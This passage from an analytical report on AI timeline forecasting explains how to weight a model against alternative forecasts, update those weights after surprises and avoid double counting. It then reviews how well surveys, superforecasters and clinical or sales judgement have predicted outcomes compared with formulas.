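The order of the two adjustments doesn't matter if the same lags apply whether or not the model is sound. But an alternative based on, for example, how often new technologies have transformed the economy is already a forecast of wide use, so the lags should apply only to the model's part. This gives 0.7 × 61.6% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 55% by 2035. Applying the lags to both parts would give 52%, but would count part of the delay twice.

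### Shifting, stretching and "never"

Forecasters often move the median directly instead of using a formula. They still have to decide how to change the rest of the curve, and that choice matters most for the earliest dates. In the example, shifting the whole curve two years later gives 68% by 2035, the same as the weighted average. But the shift gives 30% by 2030 and 0% by 2028, while the weighted average gives 41% and 24%. The shift therefore rules out the next two years, which few people who think a model is somewhat too fast intend.

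Stretching the curve avoids this. If every wait from the end of 2026 becomes two-sevenths longer, the probabilities are 23%, 41% and 68%, almost the same as with 30% doubt. Readers could not tell from these three figures alone which method the forecaster had used. The methods differ at later dates, because a stretched curve eventually reaches whatever level the model reaches, while the weighted average stays lower if the alternative levels off.

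Lifland's adjustment in December 2025 delayed his 90th percentile by proportionally more than his median, so it was neither a shift nor an even stretch. He stretched the median by roughly 30%, which would have moved the 90th percentile only to the early 2070s, but he put it at 2085. A small weight on a much slower alternative has this effect, because it barely changes the forecast for the years in which the model places most arrivals but accounts for much of the probability that remains decades later.

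A forecaster may also get a different answer by adjusting dates than by adjusting probabilities. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave hugely different answers depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year at which it would reach a given probability. So someone who has moved a median by two years should also check how that changed the probability of reaching the milestone by 2028.

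A forecaster who reserves probability for "never" is taking the weighted average with an alternative that gives the milestone zero probability by every date. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the milestone will never happen, each of the model's probabilities falls by a tenth, to 27%, 45% and 72%, and the median moves to late 2031. The forecast may then have no 90th percentile, because the cumulative probability can approach 90% without reaching it.

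Before making this change, the forecaster has to check whether the model already includes it. The biological anchors model, for example, allows for the possibility that no amount of computation would be enough. A forecaster who used that allowance and then removed another 10% for the same reason would count the same doubt twice.

### Weighting several models

With more than one model, the formula extends to *P* = *w*₁*M*₁ + *w*₂*M*₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1. Epoch AI did this in a review of timelines forecasts from 2022 and earlier. Eight of its staff judged how likely each of five models was to have essentially accurate assumptions and methods, and the review averaged their weights:

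| Model and its basis | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors: affordable computation | 0.50 | 8% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors: years of research without success | 0.28 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions: past changes in how economies produce | 0.16 | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Insights: rate of major discoveries | 0.03 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation: simulating a human brain | 0.03 | 1% | 25% | 88% |
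| Epoch AI's weighted average | | 8% | 27% | 54% |

Epoch AI averaged smooth curves fitted to each model, so its totals differ slightly from the 6%, 29% and 51% calculated directly from the other rows. The forecasts are now out of date, but they show how much the weights matter. Staff gave the biological anchors model weights from 0.14 to 0.83. Using the table's figures, the probability by 2050 is 16% with the weights of the person who trusted that model least, and 41% with those of the person who trusted it most.

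The formula is strictly valid only if exactly one of the models is right. Weights that add up to 1 across five models assign zero probability to all five being wrong, and two of the models could each be partly right. Epoch AI describes the weights as rough indications of relative trustworthiness and warns against reading them as exact probabilities. For an all-things-considered forecast, a forecaster should reserve some weight for "none of these" and give an alternative forecast for that case.

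Epoch AI instead combined people's forecasts by averaging the logarithms of their odds. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* rejects that method in general. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log odds gives each event 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. Commenters reply that on the forecasting site Metaculus, averages of log odds have scored better than averages of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions.

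The case for averaging probabilities rather than log odds is stronger for models than for people's forecasts. The choice hardly matters in the running example, where averaging log odds gives 22%, 40% and 70%. But if the alternative for 2035 were 0.1%, averaging log odds with the same weights would give 25%, while the weighted average of the probabilities would be 56%. Someone who is 70% sure that the model is sound, and accepts that a sound model implies 80%, cannot consistently go below 56%. This doesn't apply to people's forecasts, because each may already allow for doubts about every model, so a forecaster combining them isn't choosing which one is true.

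### Reweighting simulated runs

A forecaster may want to adjust the date of one milestone and see what that implies for later ones. If the model produces simulated runs, the forecaster can keep them all but give some more weight than others. Each run's weight should be the adjusted probability that the milestone arrives in the same period as in that run, divided by the model's probability for that period.

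In the example, doubt lowers the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 from 30% to 24%, so each run that arrives by then counts as 0.8 of a run. Runs that arrive in 2029 or 2030 count as 0.85, and those that arrive from 2031 to 2035 count as 0.9. Runs that arrive later or never count as 1.6, because their total probability rises from 20% to 32%. Each run keeps its weight for later milestones, so the forecasts for those milestones change too. Halstead used this method in August 2026 to carry his adjusted dates for the Automated Coder through to TED-AI. Filtering, which the AI Futures Project used in November, is the extreme case in which every run counts as either one or zero.

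The method can only reweight runs already in the simulation. The late runs may be late because chips are scarce, while the forecaster expects a delay because AI will remain unreliable. Giving the late runs more weight then matches the forecaster's first date, but it also implies a future with scarce chips, and so perhaps a slow takeoff that the forecaster had no reason to predict.

### Updating the weight after a surprise

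Ignoring doubt about the choice of model makes conclusions overconfident, as Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues, in *Bayesian model averaging*, explain. The technique in their title also says how the weights should change. According to Stata, a statistical software company, it defines each model's weight as the probability of that model given the data. Bayes' theorem calculates this from the starting weight and the probability that the model gave to what happened:

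new *w* = *w* *m* / [*w* *m* + (1 − *w*) *a*],

where *m* and *a* are the probabilities that the model and the alternative gave to the surprise. If the model gave it 4% and the alternative gave it 20%, a weight of 0.7 becomes 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.060), or about 0.32. In odds, 7 to 3 in favour of the model becomes 7 to 15, because the alternative expected the event five times as strongly.

With the new weight and no other change, the forecast for 2030 falls from 41% to about 30%. That would make sense if the surprise were an unexpected stall, because a slower alternative would have assigned a stall a higher probability. It would be the wrong response to an unexpected acceleration, to which a slower alternative would presumably have assigned even less than the model's 4%. If the alternative assigned it 1%, the model's weight would rise to about 0.9, even though the model had also given the acceleration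 a low probability.

The speed-up at Anthropic was very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model, but whether a forecaster should now trust that model less depends on the alternative they were comparing it with. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up came five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to an alternative at least as fast as that scenario, and less to a long plateau. If the speed-up had a 4% probability under both the model and the alternative, the weights would not change, and the forecaster should consider whether a third possibility is missing.

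The surprise also changes what each model predicts from then on, so the full calculation is *P* = *w*′*M*′ + (1 − *w*′)*A*′, where *w*′ is the new weight, and *M*′ and *A*′ are the two models' forecasts updated on the surprise. Filtering supplies *M*′. The same evidence can be used to update both the weight and the forecasts, because how well a model predicted the event is separate from what it implies will happen next.

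METR's figure is an estimate, which weakens the update. Suppose the forecaster is only 60% sure that the surprise really happened. If it did, the model's weight is 0.32. The model gave the surprise a low probability, so if it didn't happen, the weight rises slightly to 0.74. The average of the two, weighted 60 to 40, is about 0.49.

The updated weight also depends heavily on the starting weight. After the same fully confirmed surprise, a forecaster who began at 0.5 ends at 0.17, and one who began at 0.9 ends at 0.64. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) warns that model weights are typically quite sensitive to prior assumptions, and that more data does not remove this sensitivity. Timelines forecasters have little data, so an updated weight of 0.32 is no more precise than the guesses used to calculate it.

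A single weight for a whole model may also be too crude. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, not the later step to TED-AI, so a forecaster can give each step its own weight and update only the first. Tadepalli also mentions opposing evidence. Google DeepMind has closed much of the public gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, although its results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that help from AI does not yet decide who leads. A forecaster who recalculates the weight after METR's report should also recalculate it after DeepMind's recovery.

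### When a formula only relabels an intuition

A forecaster who already knows the answer they want can choose a weight and an alternative that produce it. To turn 50% into 41%, they can use a weight of 0.7 on the model and an alternative of 20%, or 0.5 and 32%, or 0.82 and 0%. The arithmetic is correct in every case, but it adds nothing to the original hunch if the forecaster chose the inputs afterwards.

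An adjustment is better supported when someone could estimate its parts without seeing the resulting date. Adjustments for deployment lags meet this standard well, because past technologies and recent model releases provide evidence about the lags. Adjustments for specific omissions also meet it well, such as Halstead's allowance for AI that speeds up hardware production, though he still had to guess its size. A general allowance for unknown errors has weaker support. The AI Futures Project's correction to its first model, of roughly three to five years, gives some idea of how large such errors can be, but it is a single case. A forecaster who moves a median by two years because the model's date feels too early is relying on intuition.

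Intuition may still contain information that the model lacks. The AI Futures Project guesses that quantitative trend extrapolation has a better historical record than intuition alone, but its members use both. In December 2025 Kokotajlo decided that his intuition was probably wrong where it clashed with the model, but he still gave it some weight. In the formula, his intuition is the alternative forecast, and the weight on the model is how much he trusts it. This keeps his intuition separate from the model's contribution, though it doesn't make the intuition any better.

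Applying one weight to several dates can expose an adjustment that makes no sense. Suppose a forecaster who gives the model a weight of 0.7 cuts the example's 50% by 2030 to 41%, but its 80% by 2035 only to 78%. The alternative must then be 20% by 2030 and 73% by 2035, so it gains 53 points in five years while the supposedly faster model gains 30. A large computing project due in 2032 might explain that, but without some such reason the two cuts don't make sense together. Cutting 50% to 30% with a weight of 0.7 is impossible, because the alternative would have to be below zero.

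### How double counting arises

A forecaster can easily count a doubt twice by putting it into both the model's inputs and the weight given to the model. Suppose a forecaster worries about a shortage of training data and slows the model's rate of progress, which lowers its probability for 2030 from 50% to 45%. With the old weight of 0.7 and the old alternative of 20%, the forecast falls from 41% to 37.5%. But if the shortage accounted for half of the original 30% doubt about the model, the revised model should get a weight of 0.85, and the forecast is still about 41%. A forecaster who corrects a fault in the model should raise its weight, because the old weight still includes a deduction for that fault.

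A different error is to count the same evidence twice when models share it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the case of two experts who both start at 50%, gather independent evidence and arrive at 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by three to one, so together it favours "no" by nine to one, and the combined probability is 10%, lower than either expert's. Had both started at 10% and risen to 25%, the same reasoning would give 50%. Neither result is an average, and both depend on the evidence being independent. Timelines models rarely meet that condition, since most of them extend the same few trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. When two of them arrive at 25%, the combined forecast should usually stay close to 25%.

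## How accurate and how well calibrated have forecasts of AI progress been?

A forecaster who moves a model's date later expects AI to progress more slowly than the model implies. Resolved forecasts show how accurate expectations of slow progress have been, though only over periods of up to about three years. Since 2022, most groups have underestimated AI progress. The exceptions are mostly people who already believed that human-level AI was close, and some of their forecasts overestimated progress.

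### The probabilities people gave to what happened

The 2022 tournament that supplied Hadshar's model inputs had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Four of those were about how well AI would do on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to the actual outcome:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
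|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the scores, the superforecasters by more. If the four questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities each group gave the actual results would favor the experts by a factor of 65. But the four misses are probably correlated, and if the questions provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the factor falls to about eight. That is still fair evidence that the experts understood AI better, even though the two groups were equally accurate over all 38 questions.

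The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So a general expectation that technology is slow does not explain why the participants underestimated AI. Forecasters sometimes lengthen AI timelines because they think new technologies usually arrive late. In this tournament, that adjustment would have improved the hydrogen forecasts and worsened the AI forecasts.

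### Forecasters against simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' forecasts with two rules that need no judgement, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

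These results pool all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, neither of which describes AI benchmarks. The no-change rule must have failed badly on the four AI tests, since it predicts that language models will keep their 2022 scores and that no AI will win gold. Trend extrapolation may have done better than people on those four, but the pooled results cannot show whether it did.

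Later forecasts from LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, give more direct evidence. LEAP surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the technology industry. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, participants forecast the longest time horizon at 80% reliability that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest measured so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

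The experts' forecast implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months. If it grew from 1.5 hours at Kokotajlo's old doubling time of 5.5 months, it would reach 4.3 hours by the end of December. At his newer doubling time of 4 months, it would reach 6.4 hours. Todd forecast six hours, and in October he thought that was on track. In this case, a simple trend line looks likely to be more accurate than the median forecast of any group on the panel.

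Forecasters who extrapolate still have to choose which trend to continue. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but AI stayed on the faster one. In August 2025 or later, he forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025.

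His other mistake was in the scale he used. When a benchmark score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it instead of adding a fixed number of points, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Suppose a score has risen from 5% to 10% in a year. Extrapolating by adding five points a year gives 25% after three more years. Extrapolating by multiplying the odds of a correct answer by the same factor each year, which also keeps the score below 100%, gives 51%. Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

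### How much the wording matters

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do so for every occupation by 2116.

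The forecast dates for machines doing every task and every job are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. This is puzzling because jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or close to it. Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded respondents of obstacles they did not consider when asked about "every task".

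The answers also depended on whether the question asked for a year or a probability. People who gave the year by which machines would have a stated chance of being able to do every task put a 50% chance 17 years away, while people who gave the probability by fixed dates put it 34 years away. A third method was to ask researchers how far their own field had come towards human-level performance since they entered it. At that rate, the median time left to reach human-level performance was 19 years.

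The curves also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each person gives only three points, so analysts have to choose what type of curve to fit to them, and then how to combine thousands of curves. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers and average the results. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

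Changing only the wording therefore moved the researchers' median by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69. Both shifts are much larger than Lifland's adjustment of a year and a half to his model's median. A forecaster who lengthens a model's timeline because "researchers say 2047" needs to justify using the answer to that particular question.

The researchers' opinions have also changed unevenly. Between 2016 and 2022, their forecast date for machines that can do every task moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060. By 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, it had moved 13 years earlier. The researchers had at first become less optimistic about narrower milestones. Of the 18 that AI Impacts asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in the subsequent surveys.

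Those early forecasts have done reasonably well. The 2016 survey had 352 respondents and covered 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked its forecasts about six years later, when AI could write high-school essays but had not mastered laundry or the game Angry Birds. Its overall verdict on the experts was "just right". So AI researchers have not always underestimated the speed of progress, and the large misses come mostly from the period since 2022.

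### Mathematics

The largest miss so far was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, described in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem, on the equations that govern fluid flow, in September 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

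Few others did well either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), which covers 277 experts, reports that in the summer of 2025 LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

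A median of 2054 sounds far worse than a 10% chance by 2027. To compare them, each has to become a probability for the same date. If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, a median 29 years away implies a chance of about 4% by September 2026. Spreading the other forecasts evenly over their periods gives similar figures:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Rough chance by September 2026 |
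|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | median about 2054 | 4% |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027 | 4–5% |
| Todd | after joining LEAP in August 2025 | 7% by December 2027 | 3% |
| Top forecasters, as reported by Alexander | summer 2026 | 5% during 2026 | under 5% |

The questions are not identical, and the real curves may rise more slowly at first. But the researchers' forecast was probably not much worse than the others for the period that has resolved. The groups differed mainly in what they expected after 2027, and those expectations remain untested because the solution came early.

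Events with a 4% chance do happen, so one of them proves little. Todd notes that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Neither these nor the Riemann hypothesis counts for much as a further miss, because the same advance in AI is probably behind them all.

The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Coding forecasts varied widely too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the median benchmark forecasts as low, but the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by 2030. So a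 panel's median can be badly wrong even when many of its members are close.

### Forecasts that were about right, or too fast

People who expected human-level AI soon have made better forecasts of benchmarks. For a survey run by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The organisers found them mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines able to do every task better than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes:

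| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

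Four outcomes were above the median forecast and one was below. If the forecasts were unbiased and the five questions independent, at least four outcomes would still be above the median about one time in five, so this is not evidence that the group tended to underestimate progress. The forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. Based on the reasons a few dozen respondents gave, Epoch AI suggests that people did not extrapolate the existing trend and overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish high hacking scores.

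The survey's timing also helped these forecasters. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* points out that the median of the pre-announcement forecasts for the end of 2025 was already too low by the end of 2024. The 40% forecast, which looks accurate, came from people who had seen o3's result. Even so, Todd forecast a lower score several months later for a date one year further away.

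The survey's respondents and *AI 2027* were both too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. The scenario had the score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this prediction and others in February 2026. For each quantity, they calculated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Combining the categories of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as 65%.

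That figure depends on how they combined the predictions. When they combined individual predictions instead of categories, the average was 75% and the median was 84%. Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times the scenario's pace when they used a central run of the model from April 2025, but 0.66 times when they used their published curve, which contained an error. AI's contribution to research seemed to grow slowly mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. In July a preliminary update put the overall pace at about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70% to 90%.

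*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 33 months become 51, which moves the date to mid-2029. At 70% to 90% of the pace, the date falls between spring 2028 and early 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the true date would be somewhat later than this simple calculation suggests, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down.

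The scenario was too fast overall, though the speed-up at Anthropic came ahead of it. Its authors' probabilities may not have implied too fast a pace, because their medians were later than the scenario's dates, so they should have expected progress at roughly 80% of the scenario's pace. They also graded their own work.

Todd's comparison shows a similar record for the heads of AI companies. What they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and mostly only the company leaders were too optimistic. This is an informal assessment over 18 months by someone who was one of the forecasters, but experts also did better than superforecasters on AI in the tournament.

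### Direct tests of calibration

Most of these results show whether forecasts were too high or too low. They are weaker evidence about calibration, because even when a median forecast was too low, the forecaster's probability distribution may have been wide enough to include the outcome.

The AI Digest survey also asked for the probability that, during 2025, OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks the respondents underestimated how much help AI could give non-experts with biology. But three questions about one company's ratings are far too few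 to judge how well calibrated the respondents were.

In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten predictions for the year. One, given a probability of 80%, was that AI would not play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old without special training. It had already failed, because Claude Fable finished one of the games in June after about 50 hours of play. A calibrated forecaster should be wrong about one in five predictions made at 80%, so this miss is unremarkable. August was also too early to count hits and misses, because a prediction that something won't happen during the year can fail in any month but can't be confirmed until 31 December.

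### Short-range accuracy and long-range views

So far, the people who forecast benchmarks best don't agree about when AGI will arrive. If they did, their date would deserve extra weight. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The AI Digest survey had a similar result for dates. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later, and chance could easily explain the later group's very slight lead.

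Neither result shows that short-range skill is irrelevant. When questions are few and correlated, a participant's accuracy score depends largely on luck, which makes it hard to detect any relationship between skill and other measures. Someone who understands AI well might need several years of varied questions to stand out.

There is also reason to expect only a weak link between benchmark forecasts and AGI forecasts. Epoch AI describes a disagreement between Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Much of their disagreement is about what benchmarks mean. Two people can make the same forecast for every benchmark and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive if only one of them thinks the benchmarks measure most of what a job requires.

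Forecasters who predicted the best AI's RE-Bench score almost perfectly still learned little about when an Automated Coder would arrive. METR designed the benchmark to track the automation of AI research. By the end of 2025, the best AI scored 1.13 on five of the seven tasks, above the human experts' level of 1, but no company had an Automated Coder. The tasks give quick, clear feedback and rarely require doing several things at once, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

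In LEAP, forecasts of specific AI capabilities were only loosely connected to forecasts of AGI. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2037. The superforecasters were more bullish than the experts, the reverse of 2022, yet the two groups gave similar dates for AGI, 2047 and 2050.

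The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that a commercial system could outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does. The unconditional chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) and about 60% by 2065, which puts the date of even odds in the late 2050s. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* corrected its account of a similar earlier question, because panellists had predicted the panel's future opinion and readers took the answers for direct forecasts of AI progress.

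### What this means for lengthening a timeline

Forecasters who doubt a model often take their alternative forecast from surveys of researchers or superforecasters, whose predicted dates are generally later than the model's. On questions that have resolved since 2022, those groups mostly underestimated AI progress. Forecasters who use these groups' medians should therefore give them less weight or move them earlier. The record also doesn't support discounting AI forecasts on the assumption that they are usually hype.

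A milder adjustment to an aggressive model has more support. *AI 2027* is the nearest thing to a resolved test of such a model. Events moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, so they took 11% to 43% longer than it allowed. Lifland's 2025 adjustments lengthened the waits in his models by roughly 40% and 30%, near the top of that range. Lengthening the 21-month wait in Kokotajlo's hand calculation by 11% to 43% would make it 23 to 30 months, and move an Automated Coder from May 2028 to between July 2028 and February 2029. But this evidence comes from one scenario, and the quantities it covers are mostly easier to measure than the arrival of an Automated Coder. November's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is also evidence against lengthening the wait.

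Forecasters can also lengthen a timeline because AI systems score well on benchmarks before they do useful work. RE-Bench supports that adjustment for a timelines model that treats a benchmark score as the sign that research can be automated. It supports the adjustment less for a model based on coding uplift, because such a model already depends on how much AI helps programmers in practice.

Resolved forecasts provide almost no evidence about the late tail of AI timelines. Lifland's 90th percentile for an Automated Coder is 2070, which allows for the possibility that today's trends will break down. Suppose one forecaster thinks the trends have a 3% chance of breaking down each year and another thinks the chance is 10%. The first would put the probability of 18 months without a breakdown at 96%, and the second at 85%. Observing 18 months without a breakdown therefore favours the first forecaster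 by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

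## Does human judgement improve on statistical forecasts in other fields?

Forecasters have adjusted too few AI timelines, and seen too few milestones arrive, to know whether their adjustments help. Psychologists, sales planners and weather forecasters have combined formulas with their own judgement for decades, and can check thousands of cases against the outcomes. In several of these fields, people who can override a formula gain little or no accuracy on average. They do better when they know something specific that the formula leaves out.

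### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in their head, while in statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them. The statistical method did at least as well in every study, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996).

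In a 1943 comparison, counsellors and a formula each predicted the grades of first-year university students. The formula used only the student's aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

Grove later collected 136 studies comparing experts with formulas, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to parole violations and company bankruptcies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. "Clearly better" means something like being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. In most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula, and their training and experience didn't make much difference to the comparison. *Clinical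 versus mechanical prediction*, the full analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

Almost half the studies were ties, so the evidence against judgement is weaker than it first appears. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because a formula is usually cheaper, but cost hardly matters to someone forecasting AGI. The experts had extra information but rarely beat the formula, which is more worrying for such a forecaster.

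### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a formula can miss something decisive. He imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. If the sociologist then learned that the professor had broken a leg a few days ago and was in a hip cast, anyone would override the equation.

Grove and Meehl think this case, which people who distrust formulas often cite, justifies very few overrides. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and an expert overrides 20 of them. They score the same on the other 80, and only one of them is right in each of the 20, so the expert does better overall only by being right in more than 10. Since experts mostly do no better than formulas overall, their overrides cannot usually be right more often than wrong. Experts tend not to notice this because they remember the mistakes they caught and forget the correct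 predictions they overrode.

Grove and Meehl acknowledge that many disagreements between expert and formula are not deliberate overrides, since the expert may have weighed the same facts less consistently. Some well-founded overrides could be hidden among these disagreements, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated deliberate overrides from inconsistent weighing. They advised overriding a formula occasionally, but only when the evidence passes a high threshold.

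The broken leg clearly justifies overriding the statistical forecast because two things are nearly certain: the leg is broken, and people in hip casts don't go to the cinema. Few facts about AI are both this certain and this predictable in their effects. An international ban on large training runs would come close, because outsiders could confirm that it existed and it would clearly delay most milestones. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining is just as well established, but it hardly changes the forecast dates. The speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic would change a forecast substantially, but outsiders cannot see most of the evidence for it.

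Lifland's adjustment for AI that speeds up chip production partly fits the broken-leg case, in which a forecaster knows a fact that the model has missed. The model certainly omits this effect, but the size of the effect is a guess. An allowance for unknown errors does not fit the case, because the forecaster cannot point to any missing fact.

### What happened when planners changed sales forecasts

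Sales planners routinely adjust a model's forecasts, as timelines forecasters occasionally do. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. The companies were a retailer and manufacturers of medicines, food and household products. Software made the initial forecasts, and planners changed some of them to allow for things like promotions and price changes.

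The working paper behind the study, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, shows that planners changed only about 12,500 of the forecasts. The retailer supplied most of the data and left about nine in ten of its forecasts alone. The errors below are percentages of actual sales:

| Adjusted forecasts | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
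|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Across all the manufacturers' adjusted forecasts, the mean error fell by 3.6 percentage points. Lowering a forecast usually made it more accurate. Raising forecasts reduced the median error but increased the mean error, which implies that a minority of the upward adjustments made forecasts much less accurate.

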